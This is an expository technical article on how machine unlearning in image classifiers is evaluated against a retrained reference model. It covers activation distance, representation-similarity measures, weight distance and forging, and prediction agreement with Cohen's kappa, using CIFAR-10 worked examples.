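# Activation Distance and Prediction Agreement with a Retrained Model as Tests of Machine Unlearning

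## Class unlearning and the retrained model used as reference

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without some of its data. Much of the demand comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it, as Li, Zhou and colleagues observe in their survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024). Model owners may also want to remove the effects of mislabelled, outdated or deliberately poisoned data.

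A common way to check whether an unlearning method has worked is to train a second model without the unwanted data and measure how closely the unlearned model matches it in internal activations or predicted labels. Most experiments that use this check are on image classifiers, where labels make forgetting easy to score, and many remove a whole class.

Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and another 10,000 for testing. Suppose that someone has trained a classifier on it and must now make that classifier forget "automobile". The 5,000 automobile training images are the *forget set*, and the other 45,000 are the *retain set*. Three models then matter:

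- The *original model* has trained on all 50,000 images.
- The *unlearned model* is the original model after an unlearning method has altered its weights. Some methods fine-tune the network on automobile images with random labels, some push the training error on those images up instead of down, and some shrink the weights that matter most for automobiles.
- The *retrained model* starts again from fresh random weights and trains on the 45,000 retained images only, with the same architecture and the same training recipe as the original.

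### Features and scores

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, describe a classifier as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor φ turns an image x into a list of numbers h = φ(x), and a linear output layer turns those numbers into one score per class, z = Wh + b. The numbers in h are the *penultimate features*, since they are the activations of the last layer before the output. In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network that turns up in most of this literature, there are 512 of them. The ten scores in z are the *logits*. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

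p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. It computes the automobile score from the features using 512 weights and one bias. Nearly all of the network's roughly 11 million other parameters produce the features, which all ten classes share.

A model retrained without automobile images does not predict "automobile", even if its output layer still has a slot for that label. The gradient of the usual training loss, cross-entropy, with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the model's predicted probability for class k and y_k is 1 if k is the true label and 0 otherwise. Without any automobile images, y_k is always 0 for that class, so every training step pushes the automobile score down. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, retrained a model for each class they removed, and none of these models predicted its removed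 class. The retrained model still has to give a photograph of a car some label, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that the label tends to be "truck".

### A whole class or scattered examples

If the request covers 500 images picked at random from all ten classes, about 50 of them are automobiles, and some 4,950 automobiles stay in the training data. A model retrained without the 500 images will still recognise most of them, for the same reason that it recognises most test images. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports two such settings, in which retrained models correctly classified about 92% and 86% of the forget set, compared with about 92% of ordinary test images in both.

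Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain the pattern with a memorisation score from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman. For a training image x with label y, the score is

Pr(a model trained with x gives y) − Pr(a model trained without x gives y),

with the probabilities taken over the randomness of training. An ordinary photograph of a car scores close to zero, because thousands of similar photographs teach the network the same thing. A picture of a cat with the label "chair" scores high, since no model would produce that label unless it had trained on that very picture. Removing an image of the ordinary kind should therefore change almost nothing.

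Low accuracy on the forgotten data can therefore mean success in one setting and failure in the other. *SUPREME* (Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning methods on a face-recognition dataset. When the task was to forget a person, fine-tuning with random labels matched the retrained ResNet-18 exactly, as neither model ever gave that person's name. When the task was to forget a random 0.1% of the training photographs, the same method left accuracy on them 49 percentage points below the retrained model's. That average is rough, because the forget set held fewer than twenty photographs and results varied a lot over the ten runs, but it is clear enough that the method caused errors that retraining would not have.

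Class unlearning also differs from unlearning a random set of training images in which images can be used for testing. After class unlearning, an experimenter can test the model on new photographs of the forgotten class to check that forgetting extends beyond the training images. No new photographs correspond to a random set of training images, so Andreou and colleagues tested on the forgotten images themselves.

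### What "removed" can mean

Someone who asks for information to be removed may only want the model to stop giving the answer. *Forget accuracy* measures this as the share of forget-set images, or of test images from the forgotten class, that the model still labels correctly. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Muizz and colleagues on five of the ten classes, forget accuracy averaged 93% for the original models, 0% for the retrained models, and 0% for the models produced by each of three unlearning methods.

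A stricter requirement is that the model should retain nothing from which someone could easily recover its ability to recognize the forgotten class. Researchers check this with linear probes and relearning tests. A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on the model's frozen features; if it can identify automobiles, the features still separate them from the other classes. In a *relearning test*, researchers briefly fine-tune the model, usually on a few forgotten examples, and measure how fast the lost ability returns. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) introduced a version that updates the output layer with synthetic feature vectors instead of real images. They also run the test on a retrained model, because good general-purpose features can make any new class quick to learn. Only recovery beyond the retrained model's suggests earlier training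 on the class.

The third possible demand is that nobody could tell the unlearned model from one that never trained on the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out the formal version. Training is random, so the same data can lead to many different models, and the definition compares two probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the distributions are identical. It is approximate if some distance between them stays below a tolerance. A popular choice, borrowed from differential privacy, requires for every set S of possible models that

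Pr(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model in S) + δ,

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Setting ε and δ to zero gives back the exact case. For deep networks nobody can check this condition directly, so experimenters compare particular models on particular inputs. Most use one retrained model or a handful, though *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses ten, since retrained models also differ from one another.

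*Membership inference* is one of the tests that researchers use as a stand-in. It predicts whether a given example was in the training data, often from the model's confidence on that example. The unlearned model should match the retrained model's result, which need not be zero. On CIFAR-10, Muizz and colleagues' version flagged 90% of the forget set as training data for the original models and 30% for the retrained models, which had never trained on any of it. After unlearning, the figure was below 1%, well below the 30% target. Researchers disagree about whether the test suits class unlearning. Gao and colleagues set it aside as irrelevant to whether forgotten knowledge is recoverable, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues adapt it to test whether the training data contained the class at all.

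A model can easily meet some of these demands and fail others. If the owner of the CIFAR-10 classifier disabled only the automobile score, forget accuracy would fall to zero, but every feature would stay the same. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) tested a very similar method in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*. They froze the feature extractor of a ResNet-18 and trained only the output layer to copy the original model's logits, with the forgotten class's logit set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds. The resulting model came closer to the retrained model on membership inference than any of five existing unlearning methods did, and it ranked second on a measure of the gap between output probabilities, even though its features were identical to the original model's.

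In the opposite and perhaps more surprising mismatch, a retrained model meets the strictest formal definition by construction, but its features may still distinguish the removed class. In *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), a model retrained without one handwritten digit never predicted that digit, but refitting its last layer on all ten digits raised accuracy on the missing one to about 95%. The automobile case plausibly works the same way. Photographs of trucks also contain wheels, windscreens and roads, so a network that recognises trucks has already learned many of the features it needs to recognise cars.

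An unlearning method can also aim to remove more than retraining does. Newly fitted classifiers can often recognise the forgotten classes from a retrained model's features. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) proposes a method that aims to stop them from doing so with the unlearned model's features. Someone who wants features that are useless for recognising cars might prefer such a method, but the model it produces departs from the retrained reference.

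### Unlearning or untraining

Researchers disagree about which of these goals should be called "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Is Your Algorithm Unlearning or Untraining?*, argue that the field has been using one word for two problems. *Untraining* reverses the effect of training on the specific examples in the forget set. *Unlearning*, in their usage, also removes the concept or behaviour that those examples represent, including what the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set.

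Untraining and unlearning use different reference models. Suppose the owner can find only 500 of the 5,000 automobile images. The reference for untraining is a model trained on everything else, including the other 4,500 automobile images, so it will still recognise cars. The reference for unlearning is a model trained on no automobile images, so the method has to generalise from the 500 to the rest. If the forget set contains every automobile image, the two references are the same.

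An unlearning method that works well when given all the images of a class may fail badly when given only some of them. Muizz and colleagues gave three methods just five images of a CIFAR-10 class but still compared the results with a model retrained without the whole class. They measured the difference by adding the accuracy gaps on the forgotten class and on the retained classes. Their own method ended 0.21 percentage points from the retrained model. The two older methods ended 67 and 90 points away, though both were within 0.3 points when given the whole class.

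Yoon and colleagues also want stricter terms, but they would reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, which means matching a model retrained with a precisely specified forget set left out. They would call training a language model to refuse dangerous questions something else, such as suppression or alignment. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes between removing information from a model and suppressing what it outputs.

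One objection to the new vocabulary is that researchers already distinguish "data unlearning" from "class unlearning" or "concept unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues reply that those terms leave it unclear whether they describe the method's input or its result. Giving a method a list of examples to unlearn might change nothing, affect only those examples, or remove a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could describe all three. The reply seems right, and naming the reference model removes the ambiguity in each case. When a complete class is removed, though, the dispute over terms doesn't change the reference model. It is still an open question whether matching that reference is enough for someone who wanted a model that cannot recognise cars.

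### Why retrain, and at what cost

The retrained model serves as the reference because it shows what a model can do without the forget set. It never trained on that data, so whatever it can still do with a photograph of a car must come from somewhere else. A threshold on forget accuracy or on a probe's score does not provide this comparison.

The argument weakens when "retraining" starts from a pretrained network. Muizz and colleagues also ran experiments with ViT-B/16, a larger transformer network, and started both the original and the retrained models from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which includes images of sports cars, convertibles and minivans. A model retrained from those weights without CIFAR-10's automobile class has therefore still been trained on many images of cars. It shows only the effect of leaving the class out of the final training stage.

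Retraining also takes a lot of computation, which is why approximate methods exist. Jeon and colleagues needed about 155 minutes to retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against 1.5 to 6.4 minutes for the unlearning methods they compared. On ImageNet, with a larger network and five classes to forget, retraining took more than 44 hours and the other methods between 1.4 and 13 hours. Evaluation requires many retrained models, because each forgotten class needs its own and each random seed needs another. The face-recognition experiments of Andreou and colleagues, with five people to forget and ten seeds, required fifty retrained models per architecture for that scenario alone. Outside research the comparison makes little sense, because an owner who had the retrained model could deploy it.

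Some of the retraining can be avoided. We know in advance that a model retrained without automobiles will have a forget accuracy of zero, so Muizz and colleagues could tune their methods by requiring zero forget accuracy and then maximising accuracy on the other classes. In eight of nine cases, this rule picked the same settings as a comparison with actual retrained models. But an experimenter still has to retrain a model to learn which of the nine remaining labels it would assign to a given car, or what its 512 features would look like.

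## How activation distance is computed

To measure how far an unlearned model is from a retrained one, an experimenter gives both models the same images and records the activations of the same layer in each. Every image yields two lists of numbers, one per model, and the activation distance is the average gap between them:

D = (1/n) Σ_i ‖a_u(x_i) − a_r(x_i)‖

Here x_1 to x_n are the images, a_u(x) is the unlearned model's list for image x, and a_r(x) is the retrained model's. The double bars stand for a *norm*, which turns a list of differences into a single size. The L1 norm adds up the absolute differences. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The formula works with any layer and any norm, and papers that report an "activation distance" differ in which they use.

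### Distance between output probabilities

In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) applied the L1 norm to the final activations after the softmax, the predicted probabilities. They trained networks on 500 images from five classes and made them forget 25 images of one class. They then measured the distance to a retrained model at points along the straight line in weight space from the original model to the unlearned one. On the 25 forgotten images, the distance shrank along this line and was smallest at the unlearned model. On the retained images, it started low and hardly changed. A follow-up with two more co-authors, *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020), calls the same L1 formula "activation distance" and applies it separately to the forget set, the retain set and the test set.

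Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, used the L2 norm instead and averaged only over the forget set. Andreou and colleagues credit the L1 version to *Forgetting Outside the Box* and the L2 version to Chundawat and colleagues. The idea may be slightly older, since Chundawat and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto for it.

Andreou and colleagues' formula takes the square root of the average squared L2 distance, which gives more weight to images on which the models differ a lot. If the distance between two models is 0 on half the images and 1 on the other half, the plain average is 0.5 and their formula gives 0.71.

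Suppose a classifier has four classes, and automobile is the forgotten one. The table gives the probabilities that a retrained model and three unlearned models assign to each class for one photograph of a car, with each model's distance from the retrained model.

| Model | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Cat | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – | – |
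| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| B | 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.03 |

For model A, the L2 distance is √(0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.12. The largest possible value is √2 ≈ 1.41, or 2 for the L1 norm, and it occurs when each model assigns probability 1 to a different class.

Models A and B both predict "truck", as the retrained model does, but B's prediction is close to an even guess, so it is almost five times as far from the retrained model as A's. Model C predicts "cat". When two models share a top label, the L2 distance between their probabilities is always below 1, so C's distance of 1.03 shows that its label differs from the retrained model's. Models with different top labels can also be less than 1 apart. For example, the probabilities (0, 0.51, 0.49, 0) and (0, 0.49, 0.51, 0) are only 0.03 apart.

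The distance can be large even when the two models have nearly the same forget accuracy. Chundawat and colleagues grouped the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into twenty broader ones and removed rockets from one of the vehicle groups. Their retrained ResNet-18 put 3% of rocket images in the right group and their unlearned model put 2%, but the average L2 distance between the two models' output probabilities was 0.67, almost half the maximum.

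Activation distance can also rank methods differently from forget accuracy. Andreou and colleagues tested six methods for making a vision transformer forget a person's face. Like the retrained model, the model fine-tuned with random labels never recognised the person, but its distance from the retrained model was 0.81, the largest of the six. The model produced by another method, UNSIR, still recognised the person in 36% of photographs, yet its distance was only 0.61. This is probably because fine-tuning with random labels trains a model to predict the wrong person with higher confidence than the retrained model does.

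*Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes its activation distance as the mean L2 distance between predicted probabilities. But some of its values for image classifiers go up to 1.80, which is above the maximum for the L2 norm, though possible with the L1 norm. Its values for text generation reach 142, which is impossible for a single pair of probability lists under either norm. Those values may come from comparing logits or from adding up the distances over many words.

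*Jensen–Shannon divergence* is another way to compare two lists of probabilities, p and q. It first averages them into m = (p + q)/2 and then computes

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ_k p_k log(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ_k q_k log(q_k / m_k).

Each half is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The divergence between p and q can be infinite if one model gives a class zero probability and the other does not, which is a risk with a forgotten class. Comparing each model with the average of the two avoids this. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 to 1, and models A, B and C score 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.69.

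Chundawat and colleagues report a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.04 for the rocket model. But their L2 distance of 0.67 implies a divergence of at least 0.056, even with natural logarithms, so at least one of the two figures does not follow its stated definition. They also propose a score that needs no retrained model. It is 1 minus the average divergence between the predictions of the unlearned model and those of a network with random, untrained weights, so it is highest when predictions on the forget set look random. Predictions that look random need not match the retrained model's. On rockets, the retrained model scored 0.93 and the unlearned model 0.99.

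### Outputs can match while the inside stays the same

All of these measures compare outputs. Cosma and Finke (2026) point out in *RULER* that activation distance, despite its name, does not measure the intermediate layers. A small value therefore gives no direct evidence that anything inside the network has changed.

Disabling only the automobile score can bring the distance to zero, even though it leaves every feature unchanged. Suppose the original model gives the photograph of the car the probabilities 0.90, 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005. With the automobile score disabled, the softmax divides the probability among the other three classes in proportion to their original probabilities. The result is 0, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, exactly the retrained model's output. The outputs of real models won't match this neatly.

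Golatkar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that after hiding one class's output "the model still contains information, it is just not visible outside". In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, a baseline called "delete-unit" reduced accuracy on a removed handwritten digit from 98.8% to zero. Its relearning score was 0.975, the same as the original model's and slightly above the retrained models'.

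Golatkar and colleagues compared outputs because many different settings of a deep network's weights produce the same outputs, and because they wanted to know what an outsider could learn about the forgotten data by sending the model images and reading its outputs. If those outputs are identical to those of a model that never trained on the data, the outsider can learn nothing about the data from them. But someone who has the weights can learn at least as much as the outsider, and possibly much more, so a small output distance is weak evidence about what that person could recover.

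Even an outsider can learn something from a small gap between the two models' outputs. Golatkar and colleagues' bound measures that gap relative to how much the retrained model's outputs vary when someone adds noise to its weights. On an image where those outputs hardly vary, a tiny gap can reveal a lot, and an attacker could look for such images.

### Hidden layers and the order of units

The same formula can be applied to hidden layers, for example as the L2 distance between the 512 penultimate features of two ResNet-18s. Some experiments on vision-language models do this. Qin and colleagues use a related "feature distance", which sums the absolute differences over several intermediate layers.

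The difficulty is that a network's hidden units have no fixed order. Take a network whose last hidden layer has two units, the first of which responds to wheels and the second to water. For a photograph of a car, the features are h = (4, 1), and the output layer computes

truck = 2h₁ − h₂ = 8 − 1 = 7
ship = −h₁ + 3h₂ = −4 + 3 = −1

Now swap the two units, together with the weights that lead into and out of each. The wheel unit comes second, the features are (1, 4), and the output layer computes

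truck = −h₁ + 2h₂ = −1 + 8 = 7
ship = 3h₁ − h₂ = 3 − 4 = −1

The scores are the same for this photograph and every other image, but the L2 distance between (4, 1) and (1, 4) is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24, which is more than the L2 norm of either list (4.12). In general, a permutation matrix P turns the features h into Ph and the output weights W into WPᵀ, and the scores do not change because WPᵀPh = Wh.

Nothing makes two training runs that start from different random weights put their wheel detectors in the same position, and 512 features can be ordered in about 10^1166 ways. Scale causes a similar problem, because doubling all the features and halving the output weights also leaves every score unchanged. The problem is smaller for logits, but adding 5 to all ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier still moves the logits by a distance of 5√10 ≈ 15.8 without changing the probabilities.

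Qin and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters in practice. They prefer to measure feature distances from the original model because a retrained model may have started from different weights. On CIFAR-10, the distance between their retrained ResNet-18 and the original was 1.92 both on training images of the forgotten class and on those of the other nine. Yet the retrained model had 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and the original had 100%, while both had 100% on the rest. The feature distance did not reflect this difference. It seems to have measured mainly how two training runs differ, even though both had started from the same ImageNet weights.

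### Making hidden layers comparable

One remedy, used by Cosma and Finke, is to train the original and retrained models from the same random starting weights. Each unit then starts with the same role in both networks, and the unlearned model keeps the original's units.

The two models' units may still stop corresponding during training. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, note that small errors build up during training, so even the same starting weights can lead to very different final ones. Using the same starting weights also limits the comparison to one of many valid reference models. A model retrained from another seed has had no more contact with the forgotten class, but its raw distance from the unlearned model would probably be larger.

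*Cosine similarity* deals with scale. It compares only the directions of two feature lists:

cos(h_u, h_r) = (h_u · h_r) / (‖h_u‖ ‖h_r‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that the directions are the same. Cosma and Finke use cosine similarity on penultimate features because it works for one record at a time. They compare the forgotten records with retained ones because no fixed value of the raw average indicates success. Cosine similarity still depends on the order of the units. For the two swapped units it is 8/17 ≈ 0.47, although the networks are equivalent, so the comparison still requires a shared start.

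Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the feature vector, which can affect the model's predictions. Suppose an unlearning method shrank the features of every car to a tenth of their size. Their cosine similarity to the old features would be 1, but the truck and ship scores of 7 and −1 would become 0.7 and −0.1, and the probability of "truck" would fall from 99.97% to 69%.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) handles both order and overall scale by comparing how the images relate to one another within each model. Put the unlearned model's features for n images into a matrix X, with one row per image and one column per feature, and the retrained model's into Y. Subtract from each column its own average, so that every column has a mean of zero. The linear version is then

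CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent description may be easier to picture. The product XXᵀ is an n-by-n table that holds the dot product of every pair of images' centred features, and YYᵀ is the same table for the other model. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables.

Swapping units or otherwise rotating the features does not change these tables. Suppose the two-unit network gives a car the features (4, 1), a truck (5, 0) and a ship (0, 5). After centring, these become (1, −1), (2, −2) and (−3, 3), and in the swapped network all the signs reverse. The dot product of the centred car and truck features is 4 in both networks. CKA is exactly 1, while the average L2 distance between the two networks' original features over the three images is 6.13.

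CKA has its own gaps:

- Centring hides a move of the whole class. If an unlearning method shifted the features of all cars by the same amount, so that they landed among the trucks, CKA on car images alone would still be 1. The calculation has to include other classes to register the move.
- Features that vary a lot dominate the score. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features with variances of 100 and 1, and only the second separates cars from trucks. Deleting it would lower CKA from 1 to 0.99995, although a linear probe could no longer tell the two apart.
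- Small samples inflate it. Two sets of 512 unrelated random features score about 512/(512 + n) on n images. That is 0.84 for 100 images, 0.34 for CIFAR-10's 1,000 automobile test images and 0.09 for 5,000 images. Real features are correlated, so their figures will differ, but a high score on a small forget set means little without a comparison.

Cosma and Finke reject CKA for a different reason. It gives one score for a whole set of images, not one for each record, so it cannot verify that a single person's data was erased. This limitation matters less when an erasure request covers a whole class.

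### Distance between weights

Experimenters can also skip the activations and compare the weights themselves. The usual formula is the L2 distance over all of the network's parameters,

√( Σ_j (w_u,j − w_r,j)² ),

and Li and colleagues include weight distance in their survey's list of unlearning metrics. It needs no images, but the swapped units show the problem with it, since swapping moves the weights too. A large distance is therefore compatible with identical behaviour.

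In Andreou and colleagues' face-recognition experiments, activation distance gave almost no information about forgetting. Six methods left ResNet-18 models between 31.5 and 32.3 away from the retrained model, while their gap from its forget accuracy ranged from zero to 89 percentage points. This happened even though the original and retrained models had shared a random seed. With the vision transformer, the distances varied more but still did not track forgetting. Plain fine-tuning ended 105 away from the retrained model but matched its forget accuracy to within 0.03 points, while Chundawat and colleagues' method ended 34 away with a gap of 18 points.

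A small distance does not prove forgetting either, according to Thudi and colleagues. At each training step, the algorithm averages the gradients of a small batch of examples and changes the weights accordingly. Different batches can have almost the same average gradient. Suppose a company has logged every step of a model's training, and someone asks it to make the model forget one photograph. For each step whose batch contained the photograph, the company looks for another batch, without the photograph, that would have produced nearly the same change. It then replaces the original batches in the log with these substitutes.

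The new log describes a plausible training run that never used the photograph and ends at exactly the weights the company already has. By a definition based on closeness in weights, the model already counts as having unlearned the photograph, even though nobody has changed it. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model, so proving it requires an audit of that procedure and not just the weights. Since the weights determine every activation, an activation distance of zero can't prove unlearning either.

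The argument shows that a training run without the photograph could have reached these weights, but not that an ordinary run would be likely to, and the formal definition of unlearning compares probabilities over models. Thudi and colleagues reply that a trainer could choose batches so that the probabilities match too. This seems to concede that the sampling rule would have to change, though it also supports their claim that the procedure is what matters.

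Forging also looks much harder for a whole class, because some of the original training steps raised the automobile score's bias, and no batch without automobiles can do that. The forging argument is therefore most convincing for single examples. For a class, weight distance fails mainly because equivalent networks can have very different weights.

### Choices that change the result

An activation distance is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which layer and which norm were used. "Final activations" could mean probabilities or logits, neither of which are hidden-layer activations. Model C's distance from the retrained model is 1.50 under L1 and 1.03 under L2, and averaging squared distances gives a third value.

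The choice of images can matter even more. When Qin and colleagues used Chundawat and colleagues' method to unlearn a CIFAR-10 class, the distance was 0.57 on test images of that class and 0.03 on test images of the others. Only one test image in ten belongs to the forgotten class, so the average over the whole test set would be about 0.08, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

The reader also needs to know how many retrained models there were and whether they shared the original model's random seed. A usable description might be "the L2 distance between the softmax probabilities of the unlearned model and those of one retrained model with the same seed as the original, averaged over CIFAR-10's 1,000 automobile test images."

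## How agreement with the retrained model's predictions is computed

Activation distance uses all the probabilities that two models assign to an image, but prediction agreement only checks whether their most probable labels match. In the four-class example above, models A and B therefore both agree with the retrained model, and model C disagrees with it.

Researchers compute an agreement rate by comparing the two models' labels image by image. They can also compare the models' confusion matrices, which count how often each model gives each label to images of each true class. The two methods are easy to confuse, but comparing the matrices does not give an agreement rate.

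### Comparing confusion matrices

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) defines the entry C_A,B as the number of examples of class A that a model labels as B. The paper's task is to repair a model that confuses two classes, A and B, so a fall in C_A,B and C_B,A indicates progress. An experimenter can read both counts from the unlearned model's matrix alone.

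In class unlearning, the forgotten class's row of the confusion matrix matters most, because it shows which labels that class's images now receive. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's doctoral thesis, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), compares the matrices of the original, unlearned and retrained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with "automobile" as the forgotten class. The unlearned model labelled many cars "truck" and a few "ship", which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny judged to match the retrained model. The comparison shows that the unlearned and retrained models distribute cars over the other classes in similar proportions, but not whether they give the same label to the same car.

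### Comparing labels image by image

For n images x_1 to x_n, the agreement rate is

agreement = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ŷ_u(x_i) = ŷ_r(x_i)]

where ŷ_u(x) is the unlearned model's most probable label for image x, ŷ_r(x) is the retrained model's, and the bracketed term counts 1 if they are equal and 0 if not. The same number comes from a cross-tabulation, a table with the unlearned model's labels as rows and the retrained model's as columns. Each image adds one to a single cell. Images on which the models agree fall on the diagonal, so agreement is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total. The true labels appear nowhere in this table, although the experimenter needs them to pick out the images of the forgotten class.

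*Top-1 agreement* is the share of inputs on which the unlearned and retrained models predict the same class. Outside unlearning, researchers more often report its complement, the share of inputs on which two models' predictions differ. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists "disagreement", "churn" and "jitter" among the names for the complement.

In unlearning, this agreement is usually called *completeness*, a term that goes back to *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015). Cao and Yang defined it as the percentage of inputs in a representative test set that receive the same prediction from the unlearned and retrained systems, so a mistake that both systems make counts as agreement. They measured it on a recommendation system, a spam filter for social networks and two malware detectors. The spam filter scored 99.4% and the other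 three scored 100%.

Those scores are less surprising than they would be for a deep network. One of the malware detectors relies on counts, such as how many malicious programs in the training data contain a certain feature. To unlearn a program, Cao and Yang subtracted it from each count, which leaves exactly the numbers that retraining would produce. This took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. Complete agreement therefore confirmed what already followed from the algorithm. Researchers have no such derivation for the approximate methods they apply to image classifiers, so they have to rely on the agreement rate alone as evidence.

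Cao and Yang also argued that if the two systems gave the same prediction for every input, nobody could discover that the forgotten data had ever been there, even by examining the model. Their conclusion holds if the subtraction has produced the same model, but it doesn't follow from equal predictions alone, as the example of the disabled automobile score showed. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, make the general point with two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same list but reach it by different steps.

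The word "completeness" can be misread in two other ways. A score of 99.4% does not mean that 99.4% of the information has gone. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) also uses "unlearning completeness" for a different measure, a score for a single example that is 0 if the model's output is still completely fitted to that example and 1 if the output relies purely on generalisation. A training photograph of a truck that nobody has asked the model to forget counts as full agreement if both models label it "truck", but its score in this second sense should be near 0.

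### Matching rows without matching labels

Suppose that a retrained and an unlearned model each label the same 100 photographs of cars. Their automobile rows are identical:

| Model | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Unlearned | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

These counts leave open whether the 60 "trucks" are the same 60 photographs. If the two models' labels are statistically independent, the retrained model calls 60% of the unlearned model's "trucks" trucks, and also 60% of its "ships". The cross-tabulation is then

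| | Retrained: truck | Retrained: ship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned: truck | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Unlearned: ship | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The diagonal holds 36 + 16 = 52 photographs, so agreement is 52%. Other cross-tabulations have the same totals:

| Number of photographs | Same labels throughout | Independent labels | As different as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models: truck | 60 | 36 | 20 |
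| Unlearned: truck, retrained: ship | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| Unlearned: ship, retrained: truck | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| Both models: ship | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Agreement | 100% | 52% | 20% |

Agreement cannot fall below 20%, because two groups of 60 photographs out of 100 must have at least 20 in common. In general, if the unlearned model gives label k to a share a_k of the images and the retrained model gives it to a share b_k, then

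max(0, max_k(a_k + b_k − 1)) ≤ agreement ≤ Σ_k min(a_k, b_k).

The lower limit on agreement is zero whenever no label is too common. For example, if two models each label 50 of the same 100 cars as trucks and the other 50 as ships, their rows are identical, but they may disagree about every photograph.

The upper limit is more useful. If the unlearned model called 10 cars trucks and 90 ships, while the retrained model still called 60 trucks and 40 ships, agreement could be at most 10% + 40% = 50%. Clearly different rows therefore prove that the models disagree, although the models can also disagree when their rows match.

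The independent case is the worrying one, because an unlearned model could produce it by ignoring the picture and calling each car a truck with probability 0.6 and a ship with probability 0.4. Its row of the confusion matrix would look right, even though the model had learned nothing about how the retrained model tells one car from another. Geirhos and colleagues criticise comparisons of confusion matrices because pooling over individual images loses crucial information.

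### Agreement expected by chance

Agreement of 52% may sound like partial success, but in this example it is exactly what chance would give. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Psychologists and medical researchers use it to compare people who rate the same cases, and *Similarity of Neural Network Models* gives the version for two classifiers:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = Σ_k a_k b_k

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that two models with these label shares would reach if their labels were independent. For the photographs of cars,

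p_e = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52
κ = (0.52 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.

Kappa is 1 when the models agree on every photograph. When they agree on only 20%, kappa is (0.20 − 0.52)/0.48 ≈ −0.67, which is negative because they agree less often than expected by chance. Agreement of 76% would give a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when most of the forgotten images receive one label, as may happen in class unlearning. Suppose the retrained model labels all 100 car images as trucks, and the unlearned model labels 80 as trucks and 20 as cats. The models agree on 80% of the images, but expected agreement is also 80%, so kappa is 0. The retrained model's labels do not vary, so there is no pattern across images for the unlearned model to reproduce. If both models labeled every car as a truck, kappa would be 0/0, which is undefined.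 It is therefore best to report kappa with the raw agreement rate and both models' rows.

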